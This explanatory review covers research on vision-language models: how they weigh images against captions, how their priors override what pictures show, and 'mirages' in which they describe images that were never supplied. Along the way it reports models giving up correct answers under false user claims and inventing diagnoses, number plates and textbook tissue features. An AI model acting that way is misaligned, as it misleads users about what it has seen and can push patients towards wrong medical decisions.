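If models simply favoured text, a passage should influence them more as text than as an image of the same words. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this with 13 models in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They first asked each model factual questions without evidence and kept the questions it answered the same way five times. They then gave the model a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text.

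Let *F*img be the share of questions on which the model follows the passage in image form, and *F*txt the share in text form. The gap between them is

*G* = 100 × (*F*img − *F*txt) / (*F*img + *F*txt)

A model that follows the passage 60% of the time when it is shown as an image and 40% of the time when it is given as text has a gap of +20 points. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +43 and GPT-5.4 had a gap of +15. The gaps for the other 11 models were below 10 points in either direction, and the older LLaVA models followed the text version more often.

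The results became much less stable when a model received text and an image that supported two different false answers. InternVL3-8B had a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever came last. Eight of the 13 models switched sources in this way on the same set of questions. Deng and colleagues found the opposite for Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when it came first. Asking models to balance both sources reduced the gap for one Qwen model but increased GPT-5.4's from +2 to +71.

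Another test weakens the case for unbalanced training data as the explanation. Lee and colleagues resized and divided images for an unchanged Qwen2.5-VL model the way LLaVA does. The model's gap moved from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The training data stayed the same, so it can't account for the change by itself. Preparing images for LLaVA the way Qwen does had little effect, so image preparation isn't the whole explanation either.

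These images contained only printed words, so the results apply most directly to screenshots and scanned pages. They don't show how a model would weigh a caption against a photograph of a street.

### False claims from the user

The false text can also come from the person asking. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time including a wrong answer from the user. The user might simply state the answer, present it as a belief, express confidence in it, claim expertise or say that other people agreed.

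The plain statement had the strongest effect. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 57.9% of the time after a plain statement, compared with 45.1% when the user claimed authority and 39.8% when the user appealed to other people. After a plain statement, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted the wrong answer in 78.9% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 30.8%. Rewording the messages didn't change which kind was strongest.

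The models often changed their account of the image as well as their answer. On the clock questions, for example, the first sign of giving in was usually a different reading of the clock. To test whether this reasoning affected the answer, the researchers took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and restored its earlier, correct reasoning, leaving the image and the user's claim in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers on the mathematical figures but only 31.4% on the pathology slides.

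The pathology results may partly reflect weak knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94 of 150 yes-or-no questions correctly before any pressure. If it could answer some reliably and guessed the rest with even odds, it had reliable answers to about 38 and guessed the other 112, getting 56 of those right by luck. More than half of its correct answers would then have been guesses, and it isn't unreasonable to drop a guess when somebody disagrees. This explanation doesn't apply to questions the model can reliably answer from the image.

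Users may also present a document that contradicts the image. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user dispute correct answers about medical scans, with or without a fabricated prescription. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. In one version of the script, the prescription raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. In another, it lowered the rate for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps because the crude document made the model return to the scan. As with the alarm clock, recognizing the problem often didn't help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B later gave in during 77% of the conversations where it had rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer.

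### When following the text is reasonable

Following the text is often the right choice, because a caption can contain facts that the picture doesn't show, such as the name of a town, the date or the photographer. A model that ignored all captions could not answer many of the questions people ask about news pictures.

The *VisualTrust* results give a rough estimate of how often on-screen claims must be accurate to help overall. If a share *a* of the claims is accurate, the models' average accuracy is 98.5*a* + 51.9(1 − *a*), which exceeds the 90.1% they reach without claims when *a* is above about 0.82. If nine claims in ten were accurate, the models would score about 94%, so the text would help overall even though they handled the false claims badly. But people often ask about a picture because they doubt its caption, and captions are probably accurate much less often for those pictures.

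The weight the text deserves also depends on how clear the image is. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj R M and Chandel, 2026) compares models with an ideal observer, a standard from research on human perception. If the image and the text are independent sources of evidence, the ideal observer multiplies the odds from each. Suppose a bus is either red or blue and neither colour is more likely in advance. A clear photograph favours red by 200 to 1, and a caption that favours blue by 10 to 1 only reduces this to 20 to 1. If the photograph is so blurred that it favours red by just 2 to 1, the same caption makes blue the better answer, by 5 to 1. The photograph may give no evidence of the town's name, and then the observer has to rely on the caption.

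Basavaraj R M and Chandel measured how much weight four small open models gave the image and the text, using the models' answers from the image alone and the text alone as baselines. Two LLaVA models gave the text 1.2 and 1.3 times as much weight as the image. Qwen2-VL weighted the two almost equally, and InternVL3 gave the text 0.7 times as much weight as the image.

They also found that an answer can agree with the text without being caused by it. They tested the models on pairs of cases, one with an image of A and a text about B, the other with an image of B and a text about A. Depending on the model, the answer was the same in both cases for 28% to 41% of the pairs. The models seemed biased toward that answer, whichever source supported it. A test with only one half of each pair would wrongly count some of these answers as following the text.

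A model is wrong to defer to text when the image itself answers the question. The pizza photograph shows which vegetable is on the pizza, and the video shows who put the shellfish on the grill. Neither would show where the restaurant is, and an image can't establish whether the event in it really happened. Grok was right to follow the text when it cited the community note under the airport video, because the video was AI-generated.

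The image must also reach the model in usable form. Many systems process only a sample of a video's frames. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) reports that models can resist a false claim only if the sampled frames contain the evidence, and even then they don't always resist it.

Asking about the false claim separately can show whether a model is able to check it. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) did this with 13 models, which rejected false descriptions of images 85.3% of the time when asked about them directly. When the same descriptions accompanied a task, the models got 27.6% of the tasks wrong even where they had rejected the description. An added instruction reduced this error rate to 19.7%.

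## When the picture contradicts what the model expects

A model can also misdescribe a picture when the question is the only text it receives. Vijay Vankadaru and Vasha DuTell of the University of California, Berkeley, give the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model that expects pirates to have parrots may call the bird a parrot. This error is called prior override, meaning that the model answers from its prior expectations even though the image shows something else.

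The captioning program also relied on its prior in 2018 when it mentioned a fork that wasn't in a picture of a plate of food. The pirate picture contains direct evidence against the expected answer, rather than just lacking an expected object.

### How the experiment measures a conflict

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) assembled 2,320 conflicts, each pairing a picture with a question or unfinished statement whose usual answer the picture contradicts. Five hundred come from WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately strange synthetic images, and 600 from ViLP. The remaining 1,220 come from Visual CounterFact, which shows everyday objects in the wrong colour or reverses their usual relative sizes.

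The experiment covered eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model first completed the statements without the pictures. A conflict counted for a model only if the model gave the expected answer at this stage, because otherwise the picture had no expectation to contradict. That left 391 to 425 of the WHOOPS conflicts per model.

Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The main measurement, the margin, is the difference between two of these scores:

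margin = logit("eagle") − logit("parrot")

A positive margin means the image's answer is more probable, and a negative one means the prior's answer is. A margin of 1 makes "eagle" about 2.7 times as probable as "parrot". The margin can also change when the answer doesn't. If an edit to the picture lowers the margin from 3 to 1, the model still answers "eagle", but "eagle" is much less probable relative to "parrot" than before.

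How often a model's prior overrides the image varies with the set of pictures, even for a single model. On WHOOPS, models followed the image in 64% to 82% of the conflicts, depending on the model, and their prior in the rest. The seven models with published figures on all three sets followed the image in at least 95% of the conflicts about colour, but in only 24% to 76% of those from ViLP.

### Clarity and the strength of the prior

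Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether two things affect the outcome: how clear the picture is and how strongly the model expects the usual answer. They varied the clarity by blurring the pictures or adding random noise. For the strength of the prior, they used the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model had no picture. They then fitted this formula to the results:

logit P(image wins) = *a* log(clarity) − *b*(prior strength) + *c*

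The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the answer follows the image rather than the model's expectation. Clarity is 1 for an untouched picture and 1/(1 + *σ*²) for one blurred with radius *σ*, so a one-pixel blur halves it. The weights *a* and *b* set the size of the two effects, and *c* sets the starting level.

For LLaVA-1.5, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.22. Halving the clarity changes the log odds by 0.31 × log(0.5), or −0.21, which multiplies the odds by about 0.81. Making the prior one unit stronger multiplies them by about 0.80. If the model had a 73% chance of following the image, halving the clarity would reduce that to 69%, and then making the prior one unit stronger would reduce it to 64%.

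The formula seems to understate the effect of heavy blur. From the same starting point of 73%, it gives about 43% for a blur of eight pixels, the strongest in the experiment. The measured rates for LLaVA-1.5 and two other models were 34% to 37%.

Because the two terms are added, a loss of clarity multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the prior is weak or strong. The data mostly support this. In the seven fits where the researchers blurred the pictures at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Both weights were clearly above zero in every model except Gemma-3, one of the eleven, where the effect of the prior was uncertain.

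But the two terms together explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between conflicts held out of the fitting, measured as deviance (how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes). Given one conflict where the model followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the formula ranks them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula describes two real tendencies, but it can't reliably predict individual cases, such as whether a model will call a particular eagle a parrot.

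A picture that looks blurred on a user's screen may still reach the model fairly sharp. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a large original. When the researchers blurred the pictures at full size, *a* fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

### Results from three commercial models

Vankadaru and DuTell ran a simpler version of the test on three commercial models in November 2026. They asked each model to complete the WHOOPS statements with the single most fitting word. For each model, they counted about 300 conflicts in which it gave the expected answer without the picture.

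| Model | Image wins, clear picture | Image wins, strongest blur | Image wins, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

These models followed the picture more often than the open ones, but they still gave the expected answer in 5% to 10% of the conflicts with clear pictures. The true rates may differ somewhat, because these exclude the 10% to 12% of replies that matched neither answer. Asking for the "most fitting" word may also have encouraged the expected answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran at a low reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon with a small reasoning budget, so the test doesn't show how they would do with more reasoning.

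Clarity had a measurable effect on all three models. The evidence about prior strength is weaker because the companies' interfaces didn't return usable scores for answers given without a picture. The researchers used the open models' average prior instead, and its effect was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini did return some scores, but the effect estimated from them was close to zero.

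### Editing only the contradicting object

In the pirate picture, most of the scene fits the expected answer and only the eagle contradicts it. To find out which part of a picture matters, Vankadaru and DuTell used a program to outline the contradicting object, then edited the object and the rest of the picture separately.

Turning the object grey lowered LLaVA-1.5's margin by 0.47. Turning everything else grey lowered it by 0.09, and turning a region of the same size elsewhere grey lowered it by 0.03. In ten of the eleven models, editing the object had a larger effect than editing the rest of the image, whether with grey, blur or noise. The eleventh, Gemma-3, showed this difference for blur and noise but not for grey.

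Restoring only the object in heavily blurred pictures also raised the image's win rate, by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere in the picture changed it by −2 to +6 points.

The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would also help when the picture was already clear. It didn't help in any of the nine models, and the win rate changed by between −4.5 and +0.8 points. This was one of seven failures among 19 tests whose criteria they had fixed in advance. They attribute it to the evidence in a clear picture already reaching the answer, so that making the object clearer adds nothing.

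Cropping the picture to the object usually lowered accuracy. It corrected 13% to 29% of the answers that had followed the prior but spoiled 7% to 19% of those that had followed the image, which were more numerous. For example, if a model gets 75 of 100 pictures right, and cropping corrects a fifth of the 25 errors but spoils 13% of the 75 correct answers, the model gains five correct answers and loses about ten.

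The object mattered less in real photographs. When three LLaVA models answered yes-or-no questions about them, turning the object grey moved the models' margin about as much as turning everything else grey. But the prior in that test was mostly a general habit of answering "yes" or "no", which isn't closely comparable to expecting a parrot.

### The route from the picture to the answer

The layers of a vision-language model run in order, and each one updates the numbers at every token's position. The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last position (the answer position). Evidence about the eagle starts in the visual tokens, so it has to reach the answer position to affect the prediction.

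Vankadaru and DuTell traced this route using a colour and a grey version of each picture. The margin is lower for the grey version. They ran the model on the colour version, but in one group of layers they replaced the numbers at the image positions with those from the grey version. If the margin fell as far as it did for the grey picture, the evidence must still have been at the image positions in those layers. They then did the same at the answer position.

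In the first eighth of LLaVA-1.5's layers, overwriting the image positions reproduced the whole drop, while overwriting the answer position reproduced none of it. In the last eighth, overwriting the image positions reproduced 7% of the drop and overwriting the answer position reproduced 98%. The two effects were equal 58% of the way through the network. Across all eleven models, this point fell between 53% and 74%.

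The evidence starts in the image and the model reads its answer from the last position, so the evidence had to cross from one to the other at some point. It crossed in the second half of every network. It also crossed at nearly the same depth when the picture agreed with the prior, though that comparison used as few as 19 pictures for one model. This suggests that models override the prior through the route they normally use, not through a special one for surprising pictures.

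Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, carry some of this evidence. The researchers picked the 20 heads in each model that pushed most strongly towards the image's answer and replaced each head's output with its average over many pictures, which removed its contribution. In LLaVA-1.5, this changed 10.5% of the answers that had followed the image, compared with at most 1.4% for random sets of 20 heads from the same layers. The figure was highest in Emu3, at 25.2%. In Gemma-3 it was 1.8%, but choosing the heads differently raised it to 7.4%.

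Most answers therefore survived the removal, so these heads can't be the only parts that carry the picture's evidence.

Amplifying the heads had limited success. Tripling the difference between each head's output and its average recovered 12% to 33% of the pictures that the prior had overridden, though each model had only 31 to 72 such pictures in the test. On the ViLP pictures, which weren't used to choose the heads, the selected heads did better than every random set in only five of nine models. The models also lost 3% to 12% of the ViLP answers that had followed the image, so amplification isn't a general remedy.

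### When the picture overrides the prior

Models can also make the opposite mistake, answering from the picture when the question is about general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") and about such objects in general ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). With normally coloured pictures, the models answered the general questions correctly 92% to 96% of the time. With recoloured pictures, they were correct only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

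The researchers then looked for the heads that produce the answer "red" when the question asks for the usual colour. These heads were mostly in the second half of the network, where they made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. Removing them changed 68% to 96% of those answers to the colour in the picture. When the question asked about the picture, removing the same heads changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need extra processing to answer from their knowledge.

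This is evidence against the idea that models always prefer what they learned in training, and it agrees with the high win rates for colour that Vankadaru and DuTell found. But Lietzow and colleagues analysed only cases where the model had answered both questions correctly, so the heads they found carry the prior when the question is about it. It is still unknown whether the same heads are responsible when a model wrongly answers "parrot".

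### Seeing but not believing

A model can answer wrongly even when it attends to the relevant part of the picture. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' attention, the weight they give each image patch, with regions that people marked as containing the answer. The deeper layers gave these regions much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the final answer was wrong. In one example, a model wrongly answered "nano receiver", probably because those words often appear near the brand name Logitech in its training text.

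Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether it read that information correctly. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit, so some of the errors that Liu and colleagues describe as "seeing but not believing" could be reading errors.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They measured the internal responses of ten open models to pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. If a model answers "yellow" because it failed to register the blue, its internal responses to the blue banana and a normal one should be more alike than when it answers correctly.

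But the difference between the two responses was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers also identified the colour about equally well in both cases. How strongly a model had registered the colour barely helped predict its answer, with a score of 0.528 where guessing would score 0.5.

These results suggest that most of the errors are unlikely to come from a failure to register the colour. They don't prove that the rest of the network could have used the information, since a classifier can detect patterns that the model doesn't use. In the CT scans described earlier, for instance, classifiers could detect abnormalities that had little effect on a similarity search.

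In two of the three model families with results at two sizes, the larger model used the colour in the picture more often. InternVL2 answered with that colour, such as blue for a blue banana, in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the rate rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried adjusting the internal numbers of three smaller models to favour the unusual colours, but this raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points.

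Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement by dimming the parts of the picture that received little attention and asking the question again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT improved most, from 38.5% to 49.6%. However, Qwen2.5-VL chose which region to highlight for that model and three others, so their gains don't show that they had found the evidence themselves. The other four used their own attention or that of a model in the same family, and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

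This seems to conflict with the finding that sharpening or cropping to the object doesn't help, but the tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues used questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs, where the answer may be a few small words surrounded by others. Dimming the surroundings could make those words easier to find. The eagle is already easy to find, so highlighting has less to improve.

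### Failing to see, know or use what the picture shows

Prior override is a failure to use what the picture shows. Other wrong answers happen because the model didn't recognize the subject or didn't know a fact about it. A model can identify a moth correctly without knowing where the species lives, and a clearer photograph wouldn't tell it.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated such errors in four open models. Their questions required outside knowledge about plants, animals, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They first removed any question that one of the models could answer with a blank white image, then tested each remaining question in three steps:

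1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct subject, and separately whether it showed each of three wrong ones. The model had to say yes to the correct name and no to the others.
2. If it passed, they asked the original question.
3. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question.

In one example, a model mistook China's Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City in the first step and placed it in Beijing. In another, a model recognized a pale tussock moth but gave its native range as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia.

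| Result of the tests | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't recognize the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| It recognized the subject but answered correctly only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| It recognized the subject but was wrong even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover the four models. The largest group of errors came from questions that the models couldn't answer even when given the name. These are failures of knowledge, although the test can't prove that the model lacked the fact entirely. In the middle row, the model seems to know the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture alone.

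The top row can mix what a model sees with what it knows. A model may see every detail of the palace roof without having learned which building it belongs to. To create clear failures of seeing, Vo and colleagues took pictures that the models had recognized and reduced their quality until the models no longer recognized them. Because these cases are artificial, the study doesn't show how often poor image quality causes errors in ordinary use.

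Different errors call for different remedies. Vo and colleagues had GPT-5 repair the picture, name the subject, rewrite the question or supply a fact, depending on the predicted type of error. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. In most cases, the largest part of the gain came from supplying facts, which is also what retrieved text is meant to do.

The pirate experiment can't show how a model would respond to a retrieved caption, because Vankadaru and DuTell supplied no captions, articles or search results. The weight *b* describes an expectation the model already has, so it can't predict what would happen if a web page called the eagle a parrot or a caption correctly called it an eagle.

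Their closest test added a few words before the statement to strengthen or weaken the prior in three LLaVA models. The answers moved in the predicted direction, but by 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as *b* implied. Words that named an answer also influenced the result beyond their effect on the prior. In a related test, the heads that carried a claim made in text and those that carried the picture's evidence overlapped too little to meet the researchers' criterion for a single shared mechanism. A false caption may therefore affect the answer partly through a different mechanism than a false expectation does.

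## Questions about images that were never supplied

In the pirate experiment, the model's expectations competed with a picture. Sometimes no picture reaches the model, because an upload fails, the user forgets the attachment or a program drops the file. The model then has only the question and should say that the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models often describe the missing image instead.

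The Stanford University researchers call this a mirage, meaning a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, with no mention that the image is missing. A mirage that happens to be true is still an unsupported visual claim. In Full Fact's 2026 trial, ChatGPT's answer about a car boot sale may have been a mirage, if the model couldn't open the link to the picture.

A model predicts the next word the same way with or without visual tokens, so it can continue "The image shows" with an invented description. Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages come from training that rewards correct answers whether or not the model used the image, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings.

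### Two hundred questions about nothing

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that don't exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams, handwriting and number plates. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text, with no hint that an image was missing.

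The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident visual detail more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each listing textbook features of that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper as Spanish and quoted its masthead, but at a lower reasoning setting it identified the newspaper as Chinese and quoted phrases from it.

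GPT-5 also judged the answers, counting as a mirage any answer that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rate may be somewhat too high, because a confident answer that gave only general information would also count. But an answer that described the nonexistent image at length might not count if it included the word "probably".

The wording around the question made a large difference. When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Developers use such instructions to keep answers consistent with the picture, but here the instruction implied that a picture had been supplied when none had. Mahadevan's suggested request, "Describe only what you can see", could have the same effect if the upload has failed.

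Asadi and colleagues ran these tests through developer APIs. They noticed that replies from the ordinary chat products more often mentioned that the image was missing. But when they added the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the chat products answered as if an image were present about as often as the models tested through the APIs. A program that passes a user's message to a model might well include a line like that even when the file is missing.

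### Invented diagnoses

To study medical mirages, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. Each request stated that one image was attached, though none was. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds, so the model could give a different answer each time.

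The invented findings leaned towards disease. "Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total. Some of the most frequent diagnoses, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack called STEMI, need urgent action. A person whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told to see a cancer specialist.

This tendency may come partly from the wording of the request, since "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose. The test also covered only one model. When given an open request to interpret a chest X-ray and look for abnormalities, GPT-5 invented a healthy one, with clear lungs and a heart of normal size. That answer could also do harm, because it might reassure a patient who has a real lung problem.

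Unlike the findings that LLaVA-1.5 copied from other patients' reports, these diagnoses have no source text, so checking the retrieved text wouldn't expose them.

### Benchmark scores without images

Developers usually judge how well a model understands images by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. An image-removed test asks the same questions without the images, to see how far the answers depended on them. Asadi and colleagues ran it on four models and six benchmarks, three general and three medical, and expressed the result as a ratio:

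mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

These ratios include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 75% with the images and 50% without them, by guessing at random, gets a ratio of 67%. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the difference between the medical benchmarks and the others.

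Asadi and colleagues published full counts for three of the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is about medical cases, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects. Each cell gives the accuracy without images, then with them:

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8%, 61.5% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 47.9%, 76.0% |
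| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9%, 63.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 49.6%, 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1%, 68.8% | 37.9%, 77.8% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first two benchmarks, which have five options per question, and 25% on the third, which has four. Every model scored clearly higher than that without images, so the text must help. A question that describes a patient's age and symptoms, for example, may make one diagnosis much more likely than the others. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, since all the benchmarks are public. The researchers' instructions named the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the name was included.

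Lucky guesses inflate the ratios. A random guesser would score 20% on MicroVQA, and subtracting that from both scores lowers GPT-5.1's ratio from 71% to 57% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%.

The counts also conflict with one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims in *Mirage*, that accuracy without images was higher in every case than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The claim holds for the other seven pairs in the table.

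A high score without images doesn't prove that a model ignores images when it has them, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. Like a doctor, a model might guess a diagnosis from the symptoms and then confirm it on the scan. The benchmark score alone can't distinguish that from a diagnosis based only on the symptoms.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public practice questions with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it did better than all the large vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations, which included descriptions of X-rays it had never received, were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

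This doesn't mean that a text model can read X-rays. The model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, so it could have learned how the questions and their wrong options tend to be written. If the correct option were usually the most cautiously worded one, for example, a model could learn to pick it without knowing any medicine. Asadi and colleagues suspect that such patterns arise when a language model helps to write the questions. The radiologists presumably answered from the X-rays and had no reason to study the question writers' habits.

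The result is strong evidence against using the test to judge whether a model can interpret a chest X-ray, because a model without images can come first. A claim that some other model "beats radiologists" on these questions therefore carries little weight. The result doesn't directly show how the other models reached their answers, because they hadn't had the same training.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

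People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its "best guess" with a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects when told that the image was missing, and better in five.

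Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told that the image is missing, but when it behaves as if there were an image, it also draws on patterns it doesn't mention and invents a picture to match the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction to "take your best guess" leads the model to put less effort into the problem. The instruction also changed several things at once, so a fairer comparison would ask for a best guess in both conditions and mention the missing image in only one.

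Whichever explanation is right, the guessing method misses some questions that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table still got 45% to 50% of the rest right without images.

### Deleting every question that a model got right

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which they call B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, now with images, on the questions that remain. They applied this to the same three models:

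| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |

The method deleted 77% of MicroVQA, and scores that had been above 60% fell to about the level of random guessing. The method itself produces much of this effect, so the results don't establish that three quarters of the questions didn't need an image or that the models can hardly interpret a microscope image.

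A model that picks at random from five options is wrong four times out of five. If three such models guess independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is

(4/5)³ = 0.512

The filter would therefore delete 49% of the questions by luck, even if the text contained no clues. With ten models, it would delete 89%.

The rest of the deletions come from the models doing better than chance, but even these needn't mean that a question's text reveals its answer. Suppose that a quarter of the questions did reveal their answers to every model, and that the models guessed at random on the others. Each model would score about 40% without images, close to the real average, and about 400 questions would remain. If instead each model kept its real score but succeeded independently of the other two, about 219 would remain. The actual number was 240, so the three models mostly succeeded on different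 MicroVQA questions, perhaps because the text often rules out an option or two without determining the answer.

The models' correct answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks. If they had been independent, about 354 MedXpertQA-MM questions and 251 MMMU-Pro questions would have remained, but 514 and 428 did. Those benchmarks probably contain more questions that several models can answer from the text.

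The low scores on the remaining questions have a related cause. These questions were chosen because every model got them wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answer with the image will be wrong again. If a model that can't use images repeated its first answer 40% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the other four options, it would score 0.6 × 1/4, or 15%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing and almost exactly GPT-5.1's score. If the model always repeated its first answer, it would score zero. A score below 20% therefore doesn't mean that the images misled the model.

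The filter also raises the share of faulty questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that reasons well will be marked wrong with or without the image, so the filter is likely to keep the question. If 5% of MicroVQA's questions had a wrong key and the filter kept all of them, they would make up more than a fifth of the remaining 240.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even that comparison is uncertain. The only change in ranking was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, and on MMMU-Pro the gap between them after cleaning is about five questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

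Luck doesn't explain all the correct answers that models gave without images. With images, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly, but only about 56 of these were among the 240 questions that were kept. The other 661 were among the deleted questions. Without images, it had answered 335 of the deleted questions correctly and missed the other 467, which another model had got right. With images, it therefore answered at least 326 of those 467 correctly, or about 70%, compared with 23% of the kept questions. If the other models had merely been lucky, the two rates should have been about the same. The deleted questions were easier, which means that the models' answers without images did contain information.

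The MMMU-Pro scores show that the models used the images. All three had missed every surviving question without the images, but got 67% to 73% right with them. New guesses would have been right only about a quarter of the time.

Measuring how much the images raise a model's score, with every question kept, distorts the results less, and Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting this gain as well. On MicroVQA, the images added 18 points to GPT-5.1's score and 37 to Gemini 3 Pro's, although the two models' ordinary scores were only seven points apart.

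### Charts without the charts

OpenAI tests its own models by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measuring how often the model attempts an answer anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety, says that the older model o3 attempted an answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. During training, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, including answering questions about a missing image.

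The improvement didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much higher failure rates, this time separating questions with strict rules about the form of the answer from questions with lenient ones:

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

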